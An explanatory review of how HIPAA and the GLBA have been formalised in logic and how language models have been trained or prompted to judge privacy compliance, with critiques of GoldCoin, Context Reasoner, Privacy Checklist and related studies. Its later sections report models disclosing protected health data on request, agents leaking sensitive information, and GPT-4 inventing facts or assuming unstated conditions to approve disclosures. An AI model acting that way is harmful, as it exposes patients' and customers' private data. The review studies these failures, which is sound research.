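In a much larger project, DeYoung and colleagues formalised the parts of HIPAA and the GLBA that deal with passing on information. They used a new logic that they named PrivacyLFP, where LFP stands for "least fixed point", a way of handling definitions that refer to themselves. For HIPAA they covered sections 164.502, 164.506, 164.508, 164.510, 164.512, 164.514 and 164.524, which include rules on disclosures to the police and public health authorities and on patients' access to their own records. For the GLBA they covered sections 6802 and 6803, on disclosures and privacy notices.

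DeYoung and colleagues translated HIPAA into 58 positive norms, 7 negative norms and 19 exceptions, and the GLBA into 5 negative norms and 10 exceptions. The GLBA has no explicit positive norm, and under the combining rule a law without one would forbid everything, so they gave it a positive norm that is always true. The counts reflect opposite defaults, since the GLBA, unlike HIPAA, allows whatever it does not forbid.

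They left out the remaining sections because those sections don't state operational requirements. The GLBA, for example, requires government agencies to "establish appropriate standards" for the security of customer records, which no individual disclosure satisfies or violates. A provision in section 164.514 of HIPAA also doesn't regulate any particular disclosure, since it concerns a covered entity that knew of a "pattern of activity or practice" by which a recipient breached an agreement.

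The explanation fits some of the omitted sections better than others. Section 164.526 gives a covered entity 60 days to act on a patient's request to correct their records. That deadline looks about as operational as the one they did encode from section 164.524, which typically gives a covered entity 30 days to provide patients with access to their records.

DeYoung and colleagues had to extend the 2006 logic in several ways. The first was to add purpose, which HIPAA mentions often and the older logic left out. PrivacyLFP attaches a purpose to each disclosure and arranges purposes in a hierarchy, so that giving a blood test counts as treatment.

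A clause can also depend on a belief. HIPAA lets a hospital tell the police about a patient's death if it suspects that a crime caused the death. The formula for this clause therefore includes the condition believes-death-may-be-result-of-crime(p₁, q). Without that condition, the clause would let hospitals send the police the records of anyone who had died. The condition concerns what the hospital believes, so a sincere but mistaken suspicion satisfies it.

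In PrivacyLFP, people's roles can change, and people can hold a role without acting in it. A bank's customer may remain one for years but be acting as a parent or a professor at a given moment. Similarly, a psychiatrist's husband may be a physician at the same hospital, but he isn't acting as one when she talks about her day at dinner.

The older logic could express the order of events but not the time between them. PrivacyLFP can record the current time as x and require an event at a later time y, at most 365 days after x. DeYoung and colleagues use this to express the GLBA's requirement that banks send an annual privacy notice.

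An exception to a negative norm gives the sender another way to comply, so it is joined to the norm with "or". For example, the patient must have authorised the disclosure, *or* the originator must be using the notes for treatment. An exception to a positive norm narrows the permission, so it is joined with "and". A hospital, for example, may report domestic violence in some circumstances, *and* it must tell the victim that it has done so.

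The last extension deals with a self-referential clause in section 6802 of the GLBA. A company that receives customer data from an unaffiliated bank may pass the data to another outside company only if the bank could lawfully have sent them there directly. Whether one disclosure is lawful therefore depends on whether another would be, and a circular definition like this can have more than one consistent solution. If disclosure A is lawful only if B is, and B only if A is, then both could be lawful or both unlawful. DeYoung and colleagues choose the most permissive solution, on the principle that a formalisation should not add restrictions that the law lacks.

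Writing out this clause also exposed what DeYoung and colleagues consider a loophole. Suppose a bank gives data to company A, which lawfully passes them to company B, which wants to sell them to company C. The clause restricts companies that receive data *from a financial institution*, but B received them from A, so the restriction doesn't apply to B. DeYoung and colleagues propose a formula that covers any data that originated at a financial institution. Their literal reading of the clause is convincing, though a court might well read it more broadly.

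They could point out other problems but not resolve them. For example, they found no answer in HIPAA to whether a public health authority that receives information from a hospital to control a disease must use it only for that purpose. A strict reading would protect patients better, but it could leave a laboratory unable to charge for a blood test if the doctor who sent the blood for analysis forgot to mention billing.

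### What a program can check

A formula is useful only to the extent that a program can tell whether its parts are true. In a 2018 talk, Datta divided the conditions in one HIPAA clause into "grey" concepts, which are purposes and beliefs, and "black-and-white" ones. Whether a message was sent, who holds which role, and which event came first are black and white because a hospital's databases and logs usually record them.

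The type of information is harder to classify. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, count it among the objective conditions, because software may be able to infer it by analysing the data. But DeYoung and colleagues considered it too complex to define when a free-text message contains a given type of information, and relied on people to decide. Nearly every clause in both laws depends on that decision. Later researchers turned to language models to read free text.

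Purpose is hard to check because the same act can serve different purposes. A physician who opens a neighbour's file may be covering for a colleague or may be curious, and the access log looks the same in both cases. A program can require her to choose "treatment" from a menu, but her choice does not prove that treatment was her purpose. A program can also confirm that someone recorded a belief, such as the suspicion that a death was criminal, but a person with medical or legal training has to judge whether the belief was genuine.

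DeYoung and colleagues recommend that the software treat such a condition as settled in the clinician's favour, grant access, and leave the condition to be checked in a later audit. Stopping to ask a human each time could delay urgent care in a hospital.

They also suggest ways to reduce the auditors' work. If a hospital's information desk can open only the patient directory and answers only directory enquiries, then every disclosure it makes has a directory purpose, and auditors don't need to check each one. Similarly, if a bank's lawyers approve one annual notice and the bank sends it to every customer, auditors don't need to check each customer's notice separately.

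DeYoung and colleagues estimate that, with such measures, a hospital could enforce 17 of the 84 HIPAA clauses without auditing individual disclosures. Another 30 would need a little work by trained staff who aren't experts, and the remaining 37, or 44 per cent, would need substantial time from medical or legal experts. These estimates are preliminary and based on the number of clauses, not the number of disclosures. A hospital shares information for treatment far more often than it reports a suspicious death, so the proportion of disclosures that need an expert could be much smaller.

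Datta and colleagues automated part of the audit with an algorithm named *reduce*. It marks each condition as true, false or unknown, simplifies the formula, and outputs what remains for a person to check or for a later run with more information. Suppose the log records that the psychiatrist sent psychotherapy notes to another provider without the patient's authorisation. The algorithm can't yet report a violation, because an exception might apply, but it can cut dozens of clauses down to a few questions, such as whether the psychiatrist believed that someone was in imminent danger.

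Datta and colleagues tested *reduce* against the entire Privacy Rule and found that it was fast enough to handle logs of realistic size. The logs were simulated, so the test doesn't show whether a real hospital's records contain the information the algorithm needs.

### The cost of translating and maintaining the rules

The complete formalisation, with the legal text and explanations, runs to about 120 pages. Few people can write such a document, because it requires fluency in both temporal logic and health law. DeYoung and colleagues, who were computer scientists, thank Nissenbaum and others for discussions about HIPAA. Another statute would need its own translation, and the GDPR would be harder to translate than HIPAA because its principles are open-ended.

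Translators also have to supply facts that the statute leaves out because a lawyer would find them too obvious to write down. Dabral and colleagues found that their program couldn't build a coherent story without a rule for how a hospital gets a patient's information, such as by treating the patient.

Translators also cannot always work clause by clause. The GLBA's definitions section treats a consumer's legal representative as the consumer. To reflect that one definition, DeYoung and colleagues had to replace the basic "send" condition throughout their version of the GLBA with one that applies whether the consumer or the representative physically sent or received the message.

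The law also changes. In the 2002 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 164.506 still had the heading "Consent for uses or disclosures to carry out treatment, payment, and health care operations", although the Department of Health and Human Services had by then decided to drop mandatory consent for these purposes. A program based on the older text would have blocked a surgeon's routine report to the next physician until the patient signed a form.

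Because of the combining rule, a programmer can often encode a new prohibition from the department by adding one negative norm and leaving the 58 positive ones unchanged. But someone has to notice the change and work out whether it is in force, and the published text can be misleading about that. In 2024 the department restricted disclosures for investigations into lawful reproductive health care. A federal court in Texas vacated most of that rule in June 2025, in *Purl v. Department of Health and Human Services*. In August 2026 the eCFR's *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization or opportunity to agree* still began with an exception for the vacated prohibition, so a programmer who copied the text would have encoded a rule that no longer applied.

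## What does a model learn from cases generated out of a statute?

DeYoung and colleagues had to translate HIPAA's clauses themselves. In *GOLDCOIN*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) used the language model GPT-4 for most of this work. It sorted the clauses of the Privacy Rule and wrote a short story for each one that permits or forbids a flow of information. They then trained smaller models on the stories and tested those models on real court cases.

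Published court decisions on HIPAA are scarce and do not address much of the Rule, so GPT-4 invented the cases instead. It can illustrate a clause that has never been litigated, and generating the stories cost only about $100.

### From a clause to a training story

Fan and colleagues first turned the text of the regulation into a graph. Each section, paragraph and subparagraph is a node, with links from paragraphs to their subparagraphs and from provisions to the others they cite. They then joined the text along every path from the root to the lowest subparagraphs and treated each result as one norm. A fragment such as "for treatment, payment, or health care operations" means little without the earlier text on what a covered entity may do.

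The regulation yields 691 of these paths. GPT-4 labelled 269 as positive norms and 40 as negative norms. The other 382 contained only requirements, exceptions, definitions and the like, and produced no stories.

This sorting left out some important rules. Barth and colleagues wrote a negative norm as "may, only if", but Fan and colleagues call a clause negative when it describes a flow that the law bars, and they call "may, only if" a requirement. Their example of a requirement is section 164.508(a)(2), the rule on psychotherapy notes. If GPT-4 labelled a clause only as a requirement, the models were given no stories about it.

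Following single paths also leaves out part of some rules. One path permits a hospital employee to disclose patients' information if she believes in good faith that the hospital is endangering them. The Privacy Rule also requires her to choose a suitable recipient, such as a health oversight agency or her own attorney, but that condition is in the next subparagraph, which is on another path. GPT-4 happened to write about a nurse who reports unsterile instruments to the state health department, so the verdict "permitted" is correct, but the text it worked from would also have permitted her to tell a newspaper.

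For each norm, GPT-4 had to write a story of 200 to 500 words that identified the sender, the recipient, the data subject, their roles, and the type of information shared. It could add a purpose, consent, a belief or an earlier request if the clause required it. It then answered questions about the story, including which HIPAA clause governed the flow of information and whether that clause permitted it.

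Fan and colleagues used these answers to discard any story that lacked one of the seven required features, or for which GPT-4 named a different clause from the one it had started with or gave a verdict that didn't match the type of norm. They kept one story per norm, 309 in all. Two experts reviewed the stories and agreed that HIPAA applied to every one. They found the wrong verdict in only three. GPT-4 had mislabelled the underlying clause in each, and two of the three came from the 40 negative norms.

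The stories are tidier than real disputes. In one, a clinic's administrator sends a patient's record to a drug company without her consent and "in exchange for financial remuneration", which is almost the wording of the clause against selling records. The story about the nurse ends by identifying the sender and recipient, although the prompt prohibited this.

In the training examples for compliance, the model is given a story and must output, in order, the features of the flow, the number and text of the relevant clause, and "permit" or "forbid". For applicability, it must output the features and whether HIPAA applies. That task also needs cases outside HIPAA, so Fan and colleagues took 309 from the Caselaw Access Project, Harvard Law School's digital collection of American court decisions. In one, a taxpayer sued the government for disclosing her tax return.

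### Results on court cases

The test set came from the same collection and had 107 cases that involve HIPAA and 107 that don't. GPT-4 extracted the facts, and two people with some training in privacy law corrected the results and removed the courts' reasoning. The compliance test used only the 107 HIPAA cases, most of which were lawful disclosures.

Fan and colleagues tested four open models under four conditions. In the first, the models received no training. In the second, they trained on the bare statute and learned to recite a clause when given its number. In the third, they trained on the GoldCoin cases but learned to give only the verdict. In the fourth, they trained on the same cases in the full GoldCoin format, which gives the features and clause before the verdict.

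| Task and measure | Training | MPT-7B | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability, accuracy (%) | None | 55.6 | 72.9 | 89.3 | 91.1 |
| | Statute text | 44.9 | 74.3 | 86.0 | 91.6 |
| | Cases, verdict only | 63.6 | 89.3 | 95.3 | 94.4 |
| | GoldCoin | 68.2 | 94.4 | 97.7 | 99.5 |
| Compliance, macro-F1 (%) | None | 40.8 | 47.1 | 49.0 | 56.7 |
| | Statute text | 32.4 | 41.7 | 43.2 | 59.8 |
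| | Cases, verdict only | 56.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 62.4 |
| | GoldCoin | 58.6 | 59.6 | 67.0 | 64.8 |

The best model made one mistake in 214 cases on applicability. The task is fairly easy. The same model got 91 per cent right without any training, and a lawsuit about a tax return doesn't look much like one about a medical record.

A model may also have gained a few points on applicability by recognising GPT-4's prose. In the training data for that task, every case to which HIPAA applies is a story written by GPT-4, and every other case comes from a court. GPT-4 also rewrote the HIPAA cases in the test set as stories. The one irrelevant case that Fan and colleagues print still reads like a judgment ("the plaintiff filed a complaint"), and if the other irrelevant cases do too, a model could have used the difference in style to tell the two groups apart.

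Judging compliance was much harder. Mistral-7B did best of the trained models, with a macro-F1 of 67.0, up from 49.0 without training. GPT-4, which wrote the training data, scored 65.3 with a short prompt and 67.7 when Fan and colleagues asked it to work through the steps. A small model that roughly matches GPT-4 is useful to a hospital that can't send its records to an outside company, but the result also suggests that the small model learned GPT-4's reading of HIPAA, including its mistakes.

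The verdict-only condition helps separate the effect of the cases from the effect of the steps. Averaged over the four models, compliance macro-F1 was 48.4 without training, 56.1 with verdicts alone and 62.5 with the full format. So a little over half of the gain came from seeing cases with verdicts, and the rest came from having to describe the flow and name a clause before giving a verdict. The split varied a good deal between models. Almost all of MPT-7B's gain came from the verdicts, while almost all of Mistral-7B's came from the steps.

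### Training on the text of the statute

Training models on the bare text of HIPAA lowered their scores in five of eight comparisons with the same models without that training, including the compliance scores of three of the four models. Llama2-7B began to classify most disclosures as forbidden and recognised only 36 per cent of the lawful ones. When Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison with step-by-step prompts, compliance scores again fell for the same three models.

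This is probably because reciting and judging are different skills. The recitation exercise teaches a model to produce the words of section 164.506 when it sees that number, without requiring it to recognise that a referral to a cardiologist counts as treatment. A story includes that step because it puts a particular doctor, patient and record next to the clause that covers them.

Fan and colleagues tested one low-compute method, in which they adjusted a small number of weights in models that are now old. Their results don't show that statute text is useless. They didn't train any model on the text and the stories together, and the results may not apply to a model that can look up a clause while it judges a case instead of having to remember it.

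### Correct verdicts on the wrong clause

A model may reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. Llama2-13B named the right clause in 53 per cent of the court cases, the best result of the four models, and MPT-7B did so in 35 per cent.

Llama2-13B gave the right verdict in 82 of the 107 cases but the right clause in only 57, so at least 25 of its correct verdicts came with the wrong clause. For Llama2-7B, at least 35 of 85 correct verdicts did. Some of these wrong clauses may be close to the right ones, since neighbouring subparagraphs of HIPAA often overlap.

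This weakens one of the main arguments for taking norms from the law, which is that anyone can look up the rule behind a decision. If a hospital's software cites the clause on public health reports when it approves a disclosure to the police, a lawyer who checks the citation learns nothing about whether the disclosure was lawful.

Contextual integrity did help. Fan and colleagues trained and tested the models again without the first step, in which the model lists the sender, recipient and other features of the flow. The share of correct clauses fell by 5 to 9 percentage points and compliance macro-F1 by 3 to 6 points. All four models got worse on both measures, which makes chance a less likely explanation. However, on a test of this size, 5 points is only about five cases.

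Each training story illustrates one clause, but Fan and colleagues acknowledge that real cases often depend on several. Even with better descriptions, a model trained on one clause at a time would have no examples of a prohibition overriding a permission, as happens with the psychiatrist's notes.

### A diversity measure that rewards similarity

GPT-4 wrote several stories for each norm, and Fan and colleagues chose one. They wanted a varied set, so that the models wouldn't keep seeing the same doctor and the same blood test. To compare the stories, they used ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. A high score means the texts are alike.

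For each norm, they report keeping the story with the *highest* score "to ensure optimal diversity". Taken literally, this works against diversity, because it selects the story that most resembles the others. They describe the choice this way twice, so it's probably not a typo, though they may have computed the score differently from how they describe it. Their published code should show how they computed it.

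The selection seems to have helped in any case. When Fan and colleagues picked stories at random instead, Llama2-13B's macro-F1 was 3.9 points lower on applicability and 2.5 lower on compliance. If the description is accurate, the benefit came from choosing typical stories, and the experiment provides no evidence that diversity helps.

Llama2-13B scored 56.7 on compliance with no training, 60.1 after training on stories that had not been filtered or ranked, and 64.8 with filtering and ranking. Adding more stories about the same clauses didn't help much. When Fan and colleagues generated several forbidden cases for each negative norm, increasing the total from 40 to 269, compliance fell by 1.9 points for Mistral-7B and rose by 0.8 for Llama2-13B.

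### Context Reasoner and the reward for a correct verdict

Two of the GoldCoin researchers returned to the problem a year later with many more cases. *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 6,348 cases from PrivaCI-Bench, of which 3,137 concern the GDPR, 3,000 the AI Act (the European Union's 2024 law on AI systems) and only 211 HIPAA. The AI Act cases are synthetic. Hu and colleagues used four-fifths of the cases for training and the rest for testing.

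They started from OpenThinker-7B, which other researchers had made by training Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions to mathematics, programming and science problems. Their training had two stages. In the first, DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, generated answers with reasoning for the training cases. An automatic check removed bad answers, and they trained OpenThinker-7B to imitate the remaining 5,080. Each answer includes the case's contextual-integrity parameters between the reasoning and the verdict.

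The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model worked through the same cases on its own, and a program gave it a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the label and 0 if it didn't. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusted the model to make rewarded answers more likely.

The reward depends only on the verdict. A model that says "prohibited" but cites the wrong article of the GDPR gets the same reward as one that cites the right article, so the second stage does not directly address the weakness GoldCoin exposed. Hu and colleagues measured verdicts, comprehension of the parameters and performance on general benchmarks, but not whether the model cited the right article.

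| Model | GDPR | HIPAA | AI Act | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.1 | 76.7 | 47.2 | 70.7 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 87.3 | 81.4 | 70.5 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.7 | 87.7 | 81.2 | 86.5 |
| After imitation | 91.7 | 86.0 | 84.3 | 87.4 |
| After imitation and PPO | 92.2 | 88.4 | 84.3 | 88.3 |

Hu and colleagues report a 17.6-point improvement from Qwen2.5-7B to their final model. About half of that gain was already present in OpenThinker-7B before they began training. Their own training added 8.6 points, with 7.7 from imitation and 0.9 from reinforcement learning.

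Even the 0.9-point gain overstates the effect of reinforcement learning. The HIPAA test had only 43 cases, so the rise from 86.0 to 88.4 comes from a single case. The GDPR rise comes from three cases out of 628, and the AI Act score didn't change. *ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later compared the two versions on the GDPR and the AI Act alone and reported averages of 88.0 and 88.3, a difference of about 0.2 points before rounding. Its scores for each law match the earlier ones, so it repeats the earlier result without HIPAA and adds no new evidence.

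Results on other models were no more consistent. Hu and colleagues ran both stages on six models from the Qwen family, and PPO raised average accuracy over imitation alone for three and lowered it for the other three. Reinforcement learning can teach a model something without the imitation stage, since it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the AI Act by 20 points that way, but this kind of reward had little to add after imitation.

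The newer models also had less to gain from any kind of training. Qwen3-8B averaged 85.9 per cent before training and 87.8 per cent after both stages, and on HIPAA it got one fewer case right after training than before.

### Effects on general benchmarks

Training on a narrow subject can damage a model's other abilities, so Hu and colleagues checked several general benchmarks and found gains. OpenThinker-7B rose from 68.4 to 70.5 per cent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and from 63.5 to 72.5 on LegalBench, which has 162 legal reasoning tasks. Its scores on a test of truthfulness rose by about 2 points, and it also improved at two tasks in Chinese criminal law.

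OpenThinker-7B may have lost some ability when other researchers trained it on mathematics and science, and the legal cases may have restored part of it. This seems more plausible than GDPR cases teaching a model physics. A quiz that asks who the sender, recipient or subject of a case is provides some evidence. Qwen2.5-7B answered 72.2 per cent correctly and OpenThinker-7B only 60.7. Imitation brought OpenThinker-7B's score back to 71.8, and PPO raised it to 75.3, a clearer gain than PPO made on verdicts.

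The MMLU and LegalBench comparisons start from OpenThinker-7B and leave out Qwen2.5-7B, so they don't show whether the model gained new ability or recovered ability it had lost. On Qwen3-0.6B, which hadn't gone through the extra science training, MMLU rose only from 40.2 to 40.5. The safest conclusion is that training on the generated cases does no general harm.

### New cases from the same laws

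A model that has learned the GDPR should be able to judge GDPR cases from a different source. Some of the same researchers soon provided a test of this in *Safety Compliance* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2025). They went back to generating cases from statutes, this time about the behaviour of AI systems. They followed every path through the GDPR and the AI Act, much as GoldCoin had done with HIPAA, and had DeepSeek-V3.1 write one permitted and one prohibited case for each path, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

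An 8-billion-parameter version of Context Reasoner scored 62.9 per cent on the new GDPR cases and 57.2 per cent on the AI Act cases. Qwen3-8B, which had no legal training, scored 65.4 and 56.4 per cent. Hardly anything Context Reasoner had learned from thousands of cases under these two laws carried over to cases by a different writer about different facts.

DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the new cases, but when it later judged them, it agreed with its own labels only 64.0 per cent of the time on the GDPR and 59.0 per cent on the AI Act. Either many of the labels are wrong, or the cases leave out facts that the verdict depends on. These scores are hard to reconcile with the ratings of three doctoral students, who scored a sample of 50 cases per law above 95 per cent for alignment with the law.

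Hu and colleagues also trained a model, Compliance Reasoner, on half of the new cases. It reached 77.3 per cent on the GDPR and 66.9 on the AI Act. Reinforcement learning contributed more than it had before, 1.6 points on the GDPR and 3.2 on the AI Act. But DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote both the training and test cases, and the researchers divided them at random, so roughly half of the test cases have a counterpart in the training set from the same clause. Some of the improvement may come from learning how DeepSeek-V3.1 writes a prohibited case.

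### Training without a statute

Several newer projects use the same training methods without the law. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes CI-RL, which trains an assistant on only about 700 synthetic tasks. Each task includes some personal details that the assistant should share and others that it should withhold. The paper reports that the training reduced inappropriate disclosure without harming the assistant's work, and that the improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, which tests what AI agents reveal when they act for a user. Context Reasoner did not show this kind of transfer on the new legal cases.

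CI-RL's reward is the share of permitted details that appear in the answer minus the share of forbidden ones. *It Takes Two* (2026) argues that a single score like this is too coarse because it doesn't show which detail the model got wrong. It also objects to imitation training of the kind GoldCoin uses, because good examples are expensive and a model can make mistakes once its own answers depart from them.

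*It Takes Two* instead has the model explain why each detail does or doesn't belong in the answer. One copy of the model then reads the reasons for sharing, and another the reasons for withholding. Training pushes the model towards answers to which both copies assign high probability. In the paper's experiments, this method did better than CI-RL's at completing tasks while withholding what the assistant shouldn't share.

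Both projects permit a detail if the task needs it. This rule resembles data minimisation in the GDPR, but it is a poor substitute for a law, since HIPAA restricts some details, such as psychotherapy notes, even when they would be useful. This work also still has far to go. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) also trains agents by reinforcement learning, and its model leaked sensitive information in 38.3 per cent of PrivacyLens cases, which tied for the lowest rate in its comparison.

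Other researchers have gone back to explicit rules. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) turns a regulation into executable code and tests that code on the GDPR and AI Act cases in PrivaCI-Bench. Qwen2.5-7B is the default model for judging the cases. Compliance is scored article by article, so a mistake about which article applies shows up even when the overall verdict is correct.

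## How does a legal checklist work when a model consults it?

The simplest way to apply privacy law to a model is to tell it to obey the law. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 81 medical requests that would breach HIPAA or the GDPR if fulfilled. Adding an instruction to follow both laws only cut the average rate of improper disclosure from 86 to 67 per cent.

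A legal checklist is a structured store of rules and definitions that a model consults while it judges a case. It gives the model the relevant clauses as well as the name of the law, and requires no further training. In *Privacy Checklist*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2024) built one from HIPAA and tested it on GoldCoin's court cases. Three of these researchers had also worked on GoldCoin.

### The parts of the checklist

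Li and colleagues downloaded HIPAA's regulations from the official Code of Federal Regulations website. A program split the text at its paragraph numbers and arranged the pieces as a tree. The tree has 642 internal nodes for broader provisions, such as 164.502(a)(1), and 1,673 leaves for provisions that don't divide further, such as 164.502(a)(1)(i). As in GoldCoin, the full text of a leaf includes everything above it on the path from the root.

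The program also recorded 761 cross-references between provisions. Section 164.502(a)(1)(iv), for example, lets a covered entity disclose information under a valid authorisation. It cites 164.508, which sets out what makes an authorisation valid, and 164.502(a)(5)(i), which covers disclosures that remain prohibited even with one. GPT-4 labelled each reference as a support or an exception. Here 164.508 supports the permission, and 164.502(a)(5)(i) is an exception to it.

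GPT-4 also sorted provisions into positive norms, negative norms and "general definitions", a category for provisions that only clarify a norm. For each norm, it filled in the roles of the sender, recipient and data subject, the type of information, the purpose and the form of consent. It recorded whether the sender or the recipient was also the data subject, since HIPAA has separate rules for giving patients their own information.

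People usually describe a case in everyday words such as "surgeon" rather than HIPAA terms such as "covered entity", so the checklist includes a role graph, a set of 296 roles joined by "is a kind of" links. Li and colleagues found the roles in the regulation, looked them up in WordNet (a database that organises English words by meaning) and added broader and broader terms until they reached "person". They then added HIPAA's own terms. A surgeon is a kind of health care provider, and a provider is a kind of covered entity, so a program can follow the links from "surgeon" to "covered entity".

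An attribute graph does the same for 211 types of information, linking "surgery operative report" to "protected health information", for example. Li and colleagues built it from two expert-compiled vocabularies of personal data. The last part of the checklist is a dictionary of 54 terms that HIPAA defines.

The links simplify the law by leaving out the conditions in HIPAA's definitions. For example, they make every surgeon a covered entity, even one who takes only cash and never bills an insurer electronically. Unlike DeYoung and colleagues' logic, they also can't distinguish holding a role from acting in it.

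### One disclosure, step by step

In Li and colleagues' main example, a surgeon named Alice shares an operative report with her patient, Bob. The model first lists the features of the flow: the sender is a surgeon, the recipient and data subject are the same patient, and the information is a report on his surgery. It can also restate the event in legal terms, as a covered entity disclosing protected health information to the individual.

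The next step is to find the clauses that might apply. Li and colleagues tried three methods. The first is a keyword search with BM25, a standard formula that scores a clause E by the words it shares with the restated case. Each shared word w adds

IDF(w) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L))

to the score. Here f is the number of times w occurs in the clause, and L is the length of the clause divided by the average length. IDF(w) is larger for words that occur in fewer clauses. Li and colleagues set k₁ to 1.5 and b to 0.75. In a clause of average length, a word that occurs once therefore adds exactly IDF(w), and a word that occurs ten times adds only about 2.2 times that. In a clause twice as long, a single occurrence adds about 0.7 times IDF(w), so long clauses don't win just by containing more words.

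The formula has a drawback for a text like HIPAA. "Protected health information" occurs in so many clauses that it hardly affects the ranking, while a rare word like "psychotherapy" affects it a lot. Alice's case contains no rare legal words.

The second method compares meanings instead of words. A small model turns each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. In the version Li and colleagues tested, the program matches the roles in the case to roles in the checklist and fetches the rules attached to them.

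The third method prompts the language model to act as a lawyer and name the applicable clauses from memory. The program then discards any clause number that isn't in the checklist. This removes invented clauses but not real ones that are irrelevant to the case.

The program then uses another prompt to have the model judge whether each clause is relevant, and drops those that aren't. The model compares the facts with the remaining clauses and answers "permitted", "prohibited" or "not related". For Alice, the search should find 164.502(a)(1)(i), which permits disclosures to the individual. The model should then identify her as a covered entity and Bob as the individual, and answer "permitted".

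The checklist has no fixed rule for combining clauses. In the formulas of Barth and colleagues, a single violated negative norm forbids a disclosure, but here the model receives a handful of clauses and has to work out how they interact. If, in the case of the psychiatrist's therapy notes, the search finds the treatment clause but misses the rule on psychotherapy notes, the model would see a permission and no prohibition.

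The recorded references could prevent this, because 164.506(a) cites the psychotherapy rule as an exception. But in Li and colleagues' description, none of the three search methods follows the references.

### Accuracy on court cases

The test used 214 real cases, of which 87 were permitted disclosures, 20 were prohibited, and 107 were unrelated to HIPAA. Li and colleagues compared the search methods with prompts that supplied no clauses. One prompt let the model plan its own steps. Another, the guided prompt, told it to consider, in order, the type of information, whether HIPAA applied, authorisation and security.

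| Model (accuracy, %) | Own plan | Guided prompt | Clause numbers from memory | Keyword search | Role matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 79.4 | 72.9 | 86.4 | 87.9 | 86.0 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 87.4 | 78.5 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 68.7 | 63.6 | 71.0 | 67.8 | 79.4 |
| GLM-4-9B | 70.1 | 73.8 | 77.1 | 82.7 | 76.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.0 | 63.6 | 69.6 | 69.2 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 74.8 | 88.3 | 89.3 | 89.7 | 86.9 |
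| Average | 74.1 | 73.4 | 79.2 | 80.4 | 80.3 |

Retrieval raised average accuracy from about 73 per cent with the guided prompt to about 80. The official wording of the clauses seems to have contributed little to this gain. When the model named clauses from memory, its final prompt contained only their numbers, and average accuracy was still within about a point of the other two methods. Some of the gain may come from having the model try to identify which clause applies.

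The gain was much smaller for the strongest model, GPT-4-turbo. It got 86.9 per cent of cases right when Li and colleagues just asked it the question and 89.7 per cent with keyword search, a gain of six cases. Llama-3 gained 22 cases from the same change.

Li and colleagues also say that their guided prompt, which they based on contextual integrity, generally does about 5 per cent better than letting the model make its own plan. In their figures for real cases, however, the guided prompt did slightly worse on average and worse for four of the six models, though it helped GPT-4-turbo a great deal.

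### Errors on prohibited disclosures

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a system protects privacy. A system that recognised every case outside HIPAA but approved every disclosure within it would miss every violation. It would still get 90.7 per cent of these cases right, which is higher than GPT-4-turbo's best score.

Li and colleagues report that Llama-3's F1 score, averaged over six prompts, was 94.9 for cases outside HIPAA, 77.2 for permitted disclosures and 45.6 for prohibited ones. The checklist made the model more willing to approve disclosures. With the guided prompt, it caught 13 of the 20 prohibited disclosures but wrongly flagged 45 other cases as prohibited. With keyword search, it wrongly flagged six but caught nine of the 20, fewer than the 11 it caught when asked the bare question. Keyword search improved on the guided prompt mostly because the model recognised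 74 of the 87 permitted disclosures instead of 37.

Two of the researchers and a law student read GPT-4's reasoning on the 20 prohibited cases under three of the prompts. The most common errors were factual ones, in which the model invented facts or misread the ones it had. The checklist reduced these errors but introduced others. More than a fifth of the mistakes GPT-4 made with it came from irrelevant clauses, which the model sometimes stretched to fit the case.

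The model also tended to treat unstated conditions as met. Suppose a clause lets a hospital give a record to the police if they have a court order, and the case doesn't mention an order. The model may assume the police had one and label the disclosure lawful. Showing a model a clause that permits disclosure can therefore make it more likely to miss a violation, because it takes the conditions listed in the clause for granted.

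The *reduce* algorithm of Datta and colleagues marks a missing fact as unknown instead of making an assumption about it. Li and colleagues conclude that language models "are not ready yet to be legal agents" and need further training to stop making such assumptions. A later system, ContextLens, deals with missing facts directly.

Li and colleagues also compare the checklist with GoldCoin on the compliance task. Llama-3 with keyword search had a macro-F1 of 68.7, against 67.0 for GoldCoin's best model. They concede that the comparison isn't fair, since the models and test set-ups differ. Llama-3 with no checklist gets 65.0 by the same calculation, so most of the score comes from the newer model.

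### Two automatic translations of HIPAA

The Privacy Checklist paper found 231 positive and 32 negative norms in HIPAA, while GoldCoin found 269 positive and 40 negative. The difference is surprising because both projects used GPT-4 on the same regulation and shared some researchers. The Privacy Checklist paper doesn't explain it.

GPT-4 may have interpreted the law similarly in both projects, however. Li and colleagues report labels for 591 provisions and GoldCoin for 691. In both, 39 per cent were positive norms and between 5 and 6 per cent were negative norms. The projects may therefore have differed mainly in which passages they gave GPT-4 or how they divided them. But similar proportions don't show that the labels agreed clause by clause, and Li and colleagues don't report a comparison.

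How a program divides the text can matter, because a fragment separated from its conditions may seem to permit too much. The tree in Privacy Checklist has 2,315 nodes, so it should have 2,314 links between parents and children, but Li and colleagues report 2,098, and the discrepancy is unexplained. If some provisions are detached from their parents, their full text is missing the words of the provisions above them.

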